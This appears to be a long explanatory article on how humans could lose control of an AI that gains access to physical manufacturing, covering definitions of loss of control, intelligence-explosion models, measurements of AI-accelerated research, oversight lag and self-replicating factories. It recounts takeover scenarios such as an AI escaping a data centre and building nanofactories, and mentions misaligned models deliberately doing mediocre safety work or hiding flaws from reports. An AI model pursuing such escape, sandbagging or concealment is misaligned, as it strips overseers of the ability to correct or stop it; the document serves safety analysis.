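# Loss of human control over an AI system that gains access to physical manufacturing

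## What does it mean to lose control of an AI that can make things?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that runs on computer chips, many thousands of them for the largest systems. People make those chips, generate the electricity, run the cooling and replace whatever breaks. No AI today can do all this for itself. People therefore have a physical way to stop any AI system, whatever it has learned to do. They can cut its power or, if they can't reach the switch, stop supplying parts.

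*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI development, describes how the United States relies on Chinese factories for key data centre components. The report treats this as an opening for spying and sabotage. This reliance also matters for control, because it shows that not even a large industrial country currently makes everything an advanced AI needs.

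Cutting an AI's power stops it immediately, while withholding spare parts might take months or years to have an effect. If an AI gained control of factories, robots, engineered cells or machines that assemble objects atom by atom, it might be able to make its own chips and power plants. People could then no longer stop it by withholding things it needs.

### What counts as loss of control

People have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer correct, restrain or shut it down without causing more harm than they could bear. Governments could probably stop almost any program by switching off every power grid in the world, but this would also stop hospitals, water pumps and food supplies and kill a large part of the population, so it isn't a realistic option.

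Official definitions are similar to this and differ mainly over how permanent the loss is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026, describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the definition in the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't specify whether people could regain that ability, so on a loose reading it could include a model that ignored its operators for one afternoon. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared these and other definitions for the safety organisation Apollo Research in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreement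 on how permanent the loss must be.

Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does and to change or stop it in time. People who can watch every machine leave a factory but cannot halt the line do not have oversight. Oversight can lapse without loss of control, as when operators go a month without noticing what a system is doing and then shut it down without trouble.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An "aim" can simply be the outcome towards which a system's behaviour keeps pushing, and need not imply an inner life. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from the country's AI safety institute, notes that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so researchers mostly study whether the systems behave as intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for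 Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safeguards around it are strong enough.

An accident is usually not a loss of control. If a software fault makes a robot arm injure a worker, the harm may be serious, but the manager can still stop the line and engineers can repair the fault. However, Stix and colleagues warn that a malfunction could set off a loss of control in a system that already had enough access and resources, even if the system had no misaligned aim.

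In misuse, somebody controls the AI and uses it badly. A person who orders an AI to manufacture a weapon, and gets the weapon, is in control of the AI. The line between misuse and loss of control can also blur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the case of a person who instructs an AI to undermine human control. Afterwards, it might be that nobody could regain control of the AI, including the person who gave the instruction.

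Human extinction is one possible outcome of loss of control, but the literature does not always distinguish the two. Stix and colleagues reserve "strict" loss of control for events as severe and permanent as extinction, and use "bounded" for great damage that people can still contain, perhaps only with great effort. These categories may suit emergency planners, but they obscure a case that matters once factories are involved. People might lose control of the planet's industry and still survive, even live comfortably.

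People can lose control of an AI without the AI revolting. Singapore AISI includes scenarios in which people passively cede control as well as those in which AI systems actively undermine it. The Institute for Security and Technology's February 2026 report, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, likewise predicts a gradual onset, and its severity scale reaches its highest level when corrective measures have stopped working. A company could reach that level by handing one plant after another to an AI because the AI runs them well, even if the AI never disobeys.

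### Control at several levels

If control can be lost gradually, it helps to ask which control has been lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A truck driver who skids on a wet road loses control of the truck, but the delivery company keeps control of its deliveries because it can send another truck. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company loses control too. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments ruptured, but the iceberg opened five. Although the ship could not be kept afloat, the passengers would probably still have reached New York with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation.

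The same levels exist in manufacturing, from a single robot to a plant, a company's network of plants, the supply of electricity and chips, and finally a society's ability to feed itself and decide how to live. People could lose one automated plant to a misaligned AI and keep control of everything above it. They would cut the electricity and abandon the building. Manufacturing is a special case because it can connect the levels. If a plant makes the machinery for a second plant and the generators to run it, a local loss of control can spread to higher levels.

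Chin and colleagues also break control into components. Whoever is in control has to keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and must have enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings produce. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called the last of these requirements the law of requisite variety. A heating system that works every ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard because the heater is too small. An AI that can make things puts pressure on this capacity. Suppose inspectors can close ten unauthorised plants a month. They can keep up with an AI that opens eight a month, but if it opens twelve, they fall two further behind every month, even though their information, judgement and legal powers are as good as before.

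Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that it includes missing a train. They accept this because they want to move the discussion away from a single all-or-nothing event. The definition is too broad to identify the state in which nobody can stop an AI, but it does provide a good test for any alarming story about a factory: which level of control has been lost, and what would extend the loss to the next level up?

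### Three kinds of production

The most familiar candidate is the robot factory, an automated plant whose products include the machines that build more plants. How much such a system would need people depends on its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. RepRap, a 3D printer from the University of Bath, is an early, small example. According to *Building the Everything Machine*, an article in GOOD magazine, it could print practically all of its parts except a few standard ones such as computer chips, and a person had to put the parts together. These are large exceptions, because chips are among the hardest things that people make and assembly is the work a robot factory would need its robots to do.

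Engineered cells are already replicators, meaning that they make complete copies of themselves from materials around them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Inside each cell, ribosomes read instructions from messenger RNA and build the corresponding proteins, so the same ribosome can build different proteins from different instructions. Cells can also make harder materials indirectly, as when proteins help to lay down bone. An AI using engineered cells would have to write useful instructions and get a laboratory to put them into the cells. It would also be working with a weak building material, because the forces that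 hold a folded protein in shape are far weaker than the bonds in steel or diamond.

Atomically precise manufacturing means making objects with every atom in a planned position. "Nanotechnology" had this meaning before people applied the word to fine powders and coatings. In ordinary solution chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they happen to meet. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes the engineer K. Eric Drexler's proposal for programmable "nanofactories", perhaps the size of a desktop machine, in which arrays of tiny devices would instead hold reactive molecules and guide them into place. A data file would define the product, as in 3D printing, and the raw materials would be common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and scientists dispute whether anyone could. Drexler now regards AI-designed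 proteins as a path to atomically precise manufacturing, as he writes in AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*.

Anyone keeping watch could look for the land, power and deliveries that a robot factory needs, but a vat of altered cells looks much like any other vat.

### Where the scenario came from

Worry about machines escaping human control is about as old as computing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among those who raised it. The worry about manufacturing has a separate origin in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which proposed "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by positioning molecules. Drexler warned that such replicators, even without being intelligent, might spread faster than anyone could stop them.

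In Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), the AI comes first and then seeks manufacturing so that it can stop relying on human hands. In the chapter's best-known example, an AI with little more than an internet connection learns to design proteins, orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories and finds a person to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture yields a crude molecular machine, which helps build a better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such scenarios to a much wider readership, along with the idea that an AI might cooperate while it was weak and prepare in secret.

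Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the longest version of this story. Its sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, addresses how an AI "stuck inside a computer" could threaten anybody. In The Spectator's summary of the plot, an AI called Sable escapes from a data centre of 200,000 chips, wins human followers, pays criminals, and sets up a robotics and biological weapons laboratory in a remote barn. From there it becomes fully independent and builds nano-factories. By the end, fusion generators that copy themselves every hour heat the planet until the oceans boil.

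While setting up the barn, Sable still needs people's money and labour. Some time later it needs nobody. Whether an AI could make that transition, and how long it would take, matters more than the boiling oceans at the end of the story, but a story cannot settle either question. The transition also doesn't have to depend on nanotechnology. GOOD describes superintelligent entities bypassing human industry with self-replicating manufacturing units that use synthetic biology or "just sophisticated robotics", so the impossibility of Drexler's machines would rule out only one version of the scenario.

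### The argument in five premises

Without the plot, the argument comes to this:

1. AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. It has aims that conflict with theirs.
3. It obtains the means of production.
4. Production ends its dependence on people.
5. People can then no longer correct it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, divides its case differently. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes five key points: that AI has no ceiling at human level, that superintelligence would very likely be goal-oriented, that it would very likely have the wrong goals, that building it with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, and that a strong enough policy response could avert catastrophe. Manufacturing fits under the fourth point rather than being a point of its own, as one account of how a program could do physical harm. Engineers and biologists are probably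 better placed to check this part of the case than any other.

All five premises have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 90 per cent, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the conclusion about 59 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the result is about 3 per cent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic and are not anyone's estimates. Each probability has to assume the earlier premises because the premises are related. For example, an AI vastly more capable than people would also be more likely to get hold of factories. A person who judges each premise on its own will therefore probably arrive at too low a result. The result also covers only this one route, and people could lose control of an AI that never gains access to a factory.

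The premise about capability would be false if AI levelled off near human ability, or if it surpassed humans only at work done on a computer. MIRI argues against the first possibility by pointing out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human player in three days. An intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could widen the gap quickly. But Go, unlike chip manufacturing, has exact rules and gives immediate results. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AIs would have to spend time on physical experiments, though they doubt that this would hold a superintelligence back much. The argument depends on AI becoming superhuman at engineering, and success at games is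 only partial evidence that it will.

An AI's aims can conflict with people's without any malice. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who had nothing against ants but put a skyscraper where an ant heap stood. The premise that aims will conflict fails if developers find a dependable way to give AI the aims they intend, or if very capable systems turn out to have no lasting aims beyond the task in hand. But this has to be true of more than the typical system, because one misaligned AI is enough to start the sequence unless people or other AIs can restrain it.

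People could give an AI control of production, or the AI could take it, and the third premise fails only if neither happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists what to examine in any deployment: how critical the systems the AI touches are, how it can affect the world, and what its operators authorise it to do. It also describes economic and strategic pressures that push companies to give AI more critical roles, more ways to act and broader permissions. Keeping capable AI out of factories would therefore be expensive.

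Whether production would end an AI's dependence on people depends on closure, meaning how fully its industry can supply its own needs. An industry that made 99 per cent of its own parts would still need people if the missing one per cent were advanced chips that only human-run plants could produce. A stockpile of chips would last only some years. Production would therefore not end the dependence if a gap like this persisted and people were able and willing to keep it open. The dispute is over how much industry an AI would need to close the gap and become self-sufficient, so that its industry could keep running and growing if all people were gone.

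The last premise needs its own argument because an AI that no longer depended on people could still be vulnerable to them. People could attack its power plants, perhaps with the help of other AI systems that had stayed on their side. They would still have control if they noticed in time and were strong enough to do this without unbearable harm to themselves. The last premise could also come true before the AI became independent. If people relied on the AI for electricity, medicine and food, shutting it down might do them more harm than they could bear, even while it still relied on them for chips. Each side would then depend on the other, and the side that could hold out longer would have the advantage.

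## Could AI research speed itself up, and would oversight keep pace?

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and people would soon be far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

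Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but it doesn't settle whether improvement would speed up. Each discovery may be harder to make than the last. If AI gets twice as good at research while the remaining problems get three times as hard, progress slows.

### A model of the feedback

Economists and AI forecasters describe this contest with a short equation. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let E be research effort. Then:

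growth rate of S = c · E^λ · S^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate. The constant c sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, and doubling their number therefore less than doubles progress. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

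While people do the research, E grows about as fast as companies can hire. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E would rise with S, because better software allows more research on the same chips. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate c · S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, usually written as r = λ/β > 1.

Each time S doubles, the time it takes to double again is multiplied by 2^(β−λ). If β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last when λ = 0.6, and about 7 per cent more when λ = 0.4.

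Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that developers need about one-sixth as much training compute (calculations by chips) each year as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every 4.6 months. The table applies the equation using this as a realistic starting speed, and adds a case with much stronger feedback.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
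|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 5.4 years | 8.7 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 2.9 years | 2.5 months |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 29% shorter | 1.3 years | 6 days |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Even at r = 0.8, they take only a little over five years, so change could still be very fast without an explosion. These figures are for a case where AI does all the research from the first day and software stays far from any ultimate limit.

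Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, centred on 1.2. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. The range is wide partly because research staff and computing power have grown together for years, so it is hard to tell from past data how much each contributed.

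### Software, chip design and chip production

The equation holds the stock of chips fixed, but AI could also improve the chips and make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which a developer can start using within days on machines it already owns. In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips, which take months to manufacture, but existing plants can make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip plants, along with the equipment and power stations those plants need. Only this loop has to wait for new factories, and how fast they could multiply depends more on robots and materials than on algorithms.

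The software and chip design loops could therefore produce a superintelligence that still ran on chips from human-run plants and on electricity that people supplied. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicts that robotics will follow quickly once AI can improve itself, but says there is no reason to think that industrial production would change immediately. If that is right, people could still cut the power to a superhuman AI for a time, though how well they used that time would depend on whether they understood the AI.

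### How much AI research does AI do?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

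Those 27 hours apply to tasks with checkable answers. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, needs a way to tell whether the model succeeded. It works well for code, which either runs or doesn't, but less well for choosing a research direction, where success may be unclear or take a year to show.

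Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the upward trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

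Anthropic's June report helps show which parts of research AI does well. In one recurring test, Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 the best Claude model averaged about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

The company also tested models' judgement by showing them the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asking what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. But these moments were chosen because the researcher had done badly. On 127 others, where the researcher's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions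 only about 20 per cent of the time.

The main evidence that progress as a whole has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using an index that combines many benchmark scores, they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

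That guess matters most for an intelligence explosion and is the hardest part for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. When the acceleration first appeared earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested other possible explanations: Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or might have made an unusually large one-off increase in training compute. Progress stayed fast through October, which makes the one-off explanation less convincing but doesn't show how much of the progress came from AI researchers and how much from new training methods.

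If AI really is doubling the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more, as Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains. (Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment.) Only part of AI progress comes from software research, since developers also buy more chips. Estimates in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) can illustrate this. Training compute grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and two kinds of software improvement contribute a factor of 3 each, for a total of about 40. At double speed, a year's progress would be 40 times 40, or about 1,600. If chips still contribute 4.5, software has to contribute about 360 instead of 9, which requires software progress roughly 2.7 times as fast as before. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

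Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments stays fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra rounds this up to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

Redwood Research, a safety organisation, disputes this conversion. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it estimates that about a fivefold labour speedup would double overall progress. Anthropic had claimed that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had then observed, or about fortyfold. Staff estimates are also weak evidence. Anthropic itself notes METR's earlier finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

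### Would experiments hold it back?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that now serve a thousand people would spend most of their time waiting. Past improvements in software may also have come largely from companies buying more computing power for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds this dependence into its model, in which growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute, and software progress cannot keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. This is an assumption rather than a result, so the model shows what follows if compute does limit software progress in this way.

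To include this objection in the equation, suppose research effort is the square root of labour times experiments, as in Cotra's calculation. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling S raises E by only about 41 per cent. The effective value of λ then falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and r from 1.2 to 0.6, so progress slows down instead of exploding.

Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the number of experiments wouldn't stay fixed. Better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can do more of them. If the compute needed per experiment fell exactly as fast as software improved, r would return to 1.2. It would stay above 1 as long as each doubling of S let the same chips run at least about 1.6 times as many useful experiments.

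Whether AI research would speed itself up is a hard empirical question, because what counts as a useful method may change. Some new methods show their value only in very large training runs. If those are the methods that matter, small experiments won't reveal them.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings have ruled out the strongest version of the objection, that a shortage of experiments makes extra labour nearly worthless. Progress roughly doubled before Anthropic's compute had begun to grow faster, which should not have happened if that version were true. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of experiments will limit progress later, and always thought that version more likely. The argument also depends on METR being right that AI labour caused most of the speedup.

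In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if most chips are used for experiments rather than for the final training run. Anthropic could then make rapid progress with modest training runs and still need its data centres.

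The value of r depends on how little compute the important experiments need, which nobody has measured. Evidence since 2025 makes a software explosion look more likely than it did before, but doesn't justify predicting one with confidence.

### What happens to oversight

Oversight takes time, and an accelerating developer changes more in that time. METR's study, for example, took eleven weeks, during which AI development advanced as much as it would have in twenty-two weeks at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it would have advanced by more than two years' worth. A review could then describe last quarter's models reasonably well, but those models would no longer matter.

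There are already signs of this lag. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, which is long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double at the rate METR measured. Even well-placed evaluators could not say with confidence, months later, whether the models had crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

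Most outsiders know much less. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies.

Governments and courts have the same difficulty on a larger scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speeding up technology amounts to slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. Living through a century of technical change in ten years would be like living through it at the normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The law also requires some delays. During the COVID pandemic, the US drug regulator had to announce its advisory meetings at least fifteen days in advance, however urgent the vaccine. AI advisers could help officials understand their choices faster, but legislatures would still have to meet and vote.

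People may also lose the ability to follow the research. One Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck because engineers with AI help produce far more code than their colleagues can read. The company now has an automated reviewer check every proposed change, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a real gain, but it also moves part of the checking from people to the kind of system they are supposed to check.

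A developer could try to keep up by having AI do the safety research too. In an April 2026 trial, Anthropic gave Claude-based agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, with computing costs of about $18,000.

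This is the best argument that safety work could speed up along with everything else. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Much safety research has no such rubric. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that the METR staff who scored the results considered none of them useful. Oversight depends heavily on test design, since a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. If AI gets better at making other AI systems more capable before it gets better at finding their flaws, automation will widen the gap between capability and oversight. Models currently do better on tasks that can be checked than on tasks that need judgement, which suggests the gap will widen, though they have caught up on other skills that once looked out of reach.

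Relying on AI for safety work also assumes that the AI is trying to do it well. A misaligned model could deliberately do mediocre work or leave its own flaws out of its report, and people who could no longer follow the research would struggle to notice. Anthropic raises the possibility that, as models build their successors, today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody catches and that later generations inherit. After ten generations, the chance of such a flaw would be about 18 per cent. People could accept that risk if the ten generations took twenty years, which would leave time for repairs, but they might have far less time if the ten generations took only one year.

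Anthropic also describes a better outcome, in which aligned models find safety methods that people have missed, or are wise enough to halt development if they can't. Eth and Davidson argue that developers should put robust technical safeguards in place before they automate AI research, because there may not be time afterwards. Kaplan similarly argues that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement is the stage at which AI designs its own successors.

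### A jump within weeks, or years of warning?

Yudkowsky has long expected something close to a jump. His 2008 chapter on AI and global risk compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, and if it leads to 1.0006, it grows without limit. A tiny change in the AI could therefore start unlimited growth, with little visible beforehand. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats a "fast" takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, as a serious possibility.

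Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued the opposite in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at AI research, someone will build one that is quite good at it and already speeds up progress. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, years of obvious and disruptive change would come before the most dangerous systems.

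The events of 2026 fit Christiano's mechanism rather well, since AI that can't yet run a research programme seems to have sped one up. They fit his timetable less well, because it concerned the whole economy, and AI research has accelerated inside one company while factories and building sites have changed little. People who watch economic growth for a warning could miss this acceleration.

Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's report similarly and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Mowshowitz also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Davidson is more cautious and thinks progress after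 full automation "could go either way". Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects automated research to run two to three times faster, and doubts that society can handle that. Anthropic thinks people will most likely keep setting directions and judging results while AI does most of the other work, with human review as one of the limits on the pace of progress.

Under the equation, the two sides may partly be describing the same curve. At r = 2, there would be more than a year of rapid progress that people could follow, and then a doubling that took six days. People would have had a warning, but the last part would still feel like a jump. At r = 1.2, the tenth doubling would take two and a half months, which is fast but leaves time to react. A jump within weeks therefore needs either strong feedback or a sudden start, such as the last human bottleneck in research disappearing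 all at once.

It would be hard to tell early on which of these curves the world was on. Starting from a doubling time of 4.6 months, the next doubling would take about 4.3 months at r = 1.2 and 5.0 months at r = 0.8, a difference of less than three weeks. METR's estimates of a whole year's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so measurements this imprecise could not detect that difference. Feedback as strong as r = 2 would show up sooner, with a next doubling of about 3.3 months, but it would leave the least time to respond.

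## How fast could automated factories multiply?

AI software can improve while running on existing chips, but factories have to make any additional chips, power stations and robots. If automated factories and robots built more of themselves, physical production could grow very quickly, which researchers call an industrial explosion. The speed of this growth would largely determine how long people had to react after the first factories could run without them and before the industry became too big to stop.

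The usual measure of this speed is the doubling time. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar. At that rate, a thousand robots would become about 3,000 in ten years. If they doubled every year, they would become about a million in the same period.

### Machines that build copies of themselves

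A factory can multiply without outside help only if it can make all of its own parts. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study this problem seriously, in the 1940s. An old objection held that no machine could copy itself, because it would need a description of itself, and since the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

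Von Neumann's machine avoids this by first following its description and then copying it, as Freitas and Gilbreath explain in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts and follows the description, which is written on a tape as instructions. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any that the tape doesn't call for, and joins the right ones together. Once the second machine's body is complete, the first machine copies its tape onto the blank tape inside and switches the new machine on, so the tape never has to describe itself. Von Neumann later proved that self-reproduction was possible in a simplified mathematical world, a checkerboard where each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours.

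The sea of spare parts leaves out most of the difficulty, though. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Somebody else did nearly all the work, so the important measure is closure, the extent to which a system can make everything it needs to copy itself.

Closure covers information as well as parts, materials and energy, as Freitas and Zachary (1981) point out. A factory that makes all its own parts but takes its instructions from human operators still depends on them. Closure also requires the factory to make enough of each part, and to make it fast enough.

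Filling a gap in closure can open new gaps. If a factory can't make ball bearings, its designers can add a machine that grinds them, but that machine may need parts the factory can't make either. Freitas and Zachary show that the process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. A design that started with 1,000 parts would end with 2,000 if the average were 0.5, and with 10,000 if it were 0.9. At 1 or above, the list would never end. The world economy makes all its own machines, so a closed system is possible, at least with people in it, but nobody knows how small one could be.

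In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group sketched a closed manufacturing system for the Moon. A "seed" of 100 tons, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, would land with robots that would melt lunar soil into paving, put up a roof of solar cells and assemble plants for making chemicals, parts and machinery. After a year of setup, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components every year, enough for a complete copy. The group chose this one-year doubling time as a trial value rather than calculating it, and Freitas and Zachary call the numbers in the design crude estimates.

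In their projections, output depends heavily on how the factories cooperate. If each factory built only its own copy, total output would reach about 50,000 tons a year after ten years. If all the factories worked together on each new one, and it joined in as soon as it was finished, output would reach about a million tons a year after ten years and about 4 billion after 18, roughly the world's industrial output at the time.

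Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable, though for factories that did not copy themselves. The rest was "vitamin parts" such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. If 4 per cent of each 100-ton factory had to come from Earth, the first copy would need only 4 tons of imports, but a thousand copies would need 4,000 tons, and imports would have to double as often as the number of factories did. A system with 96 per cent closure can grow only as fast as its supply of the missing 4 per cent, so a few kinds of part might serve as control points.

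A system could also start with low closure and raise it over time. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later study of lunar manufacturing, proposes landing as little as 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely at first, and it would gradually come to supply and control itself. The industry would end up with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or with as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots if it grew faster. Starting on Earth would be easier than in either lunar design, because an AI could buy whatever it couldn't yet make.

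### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin later than an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. Data on physical work is also expensive to collect, whereas office work leaves written records.

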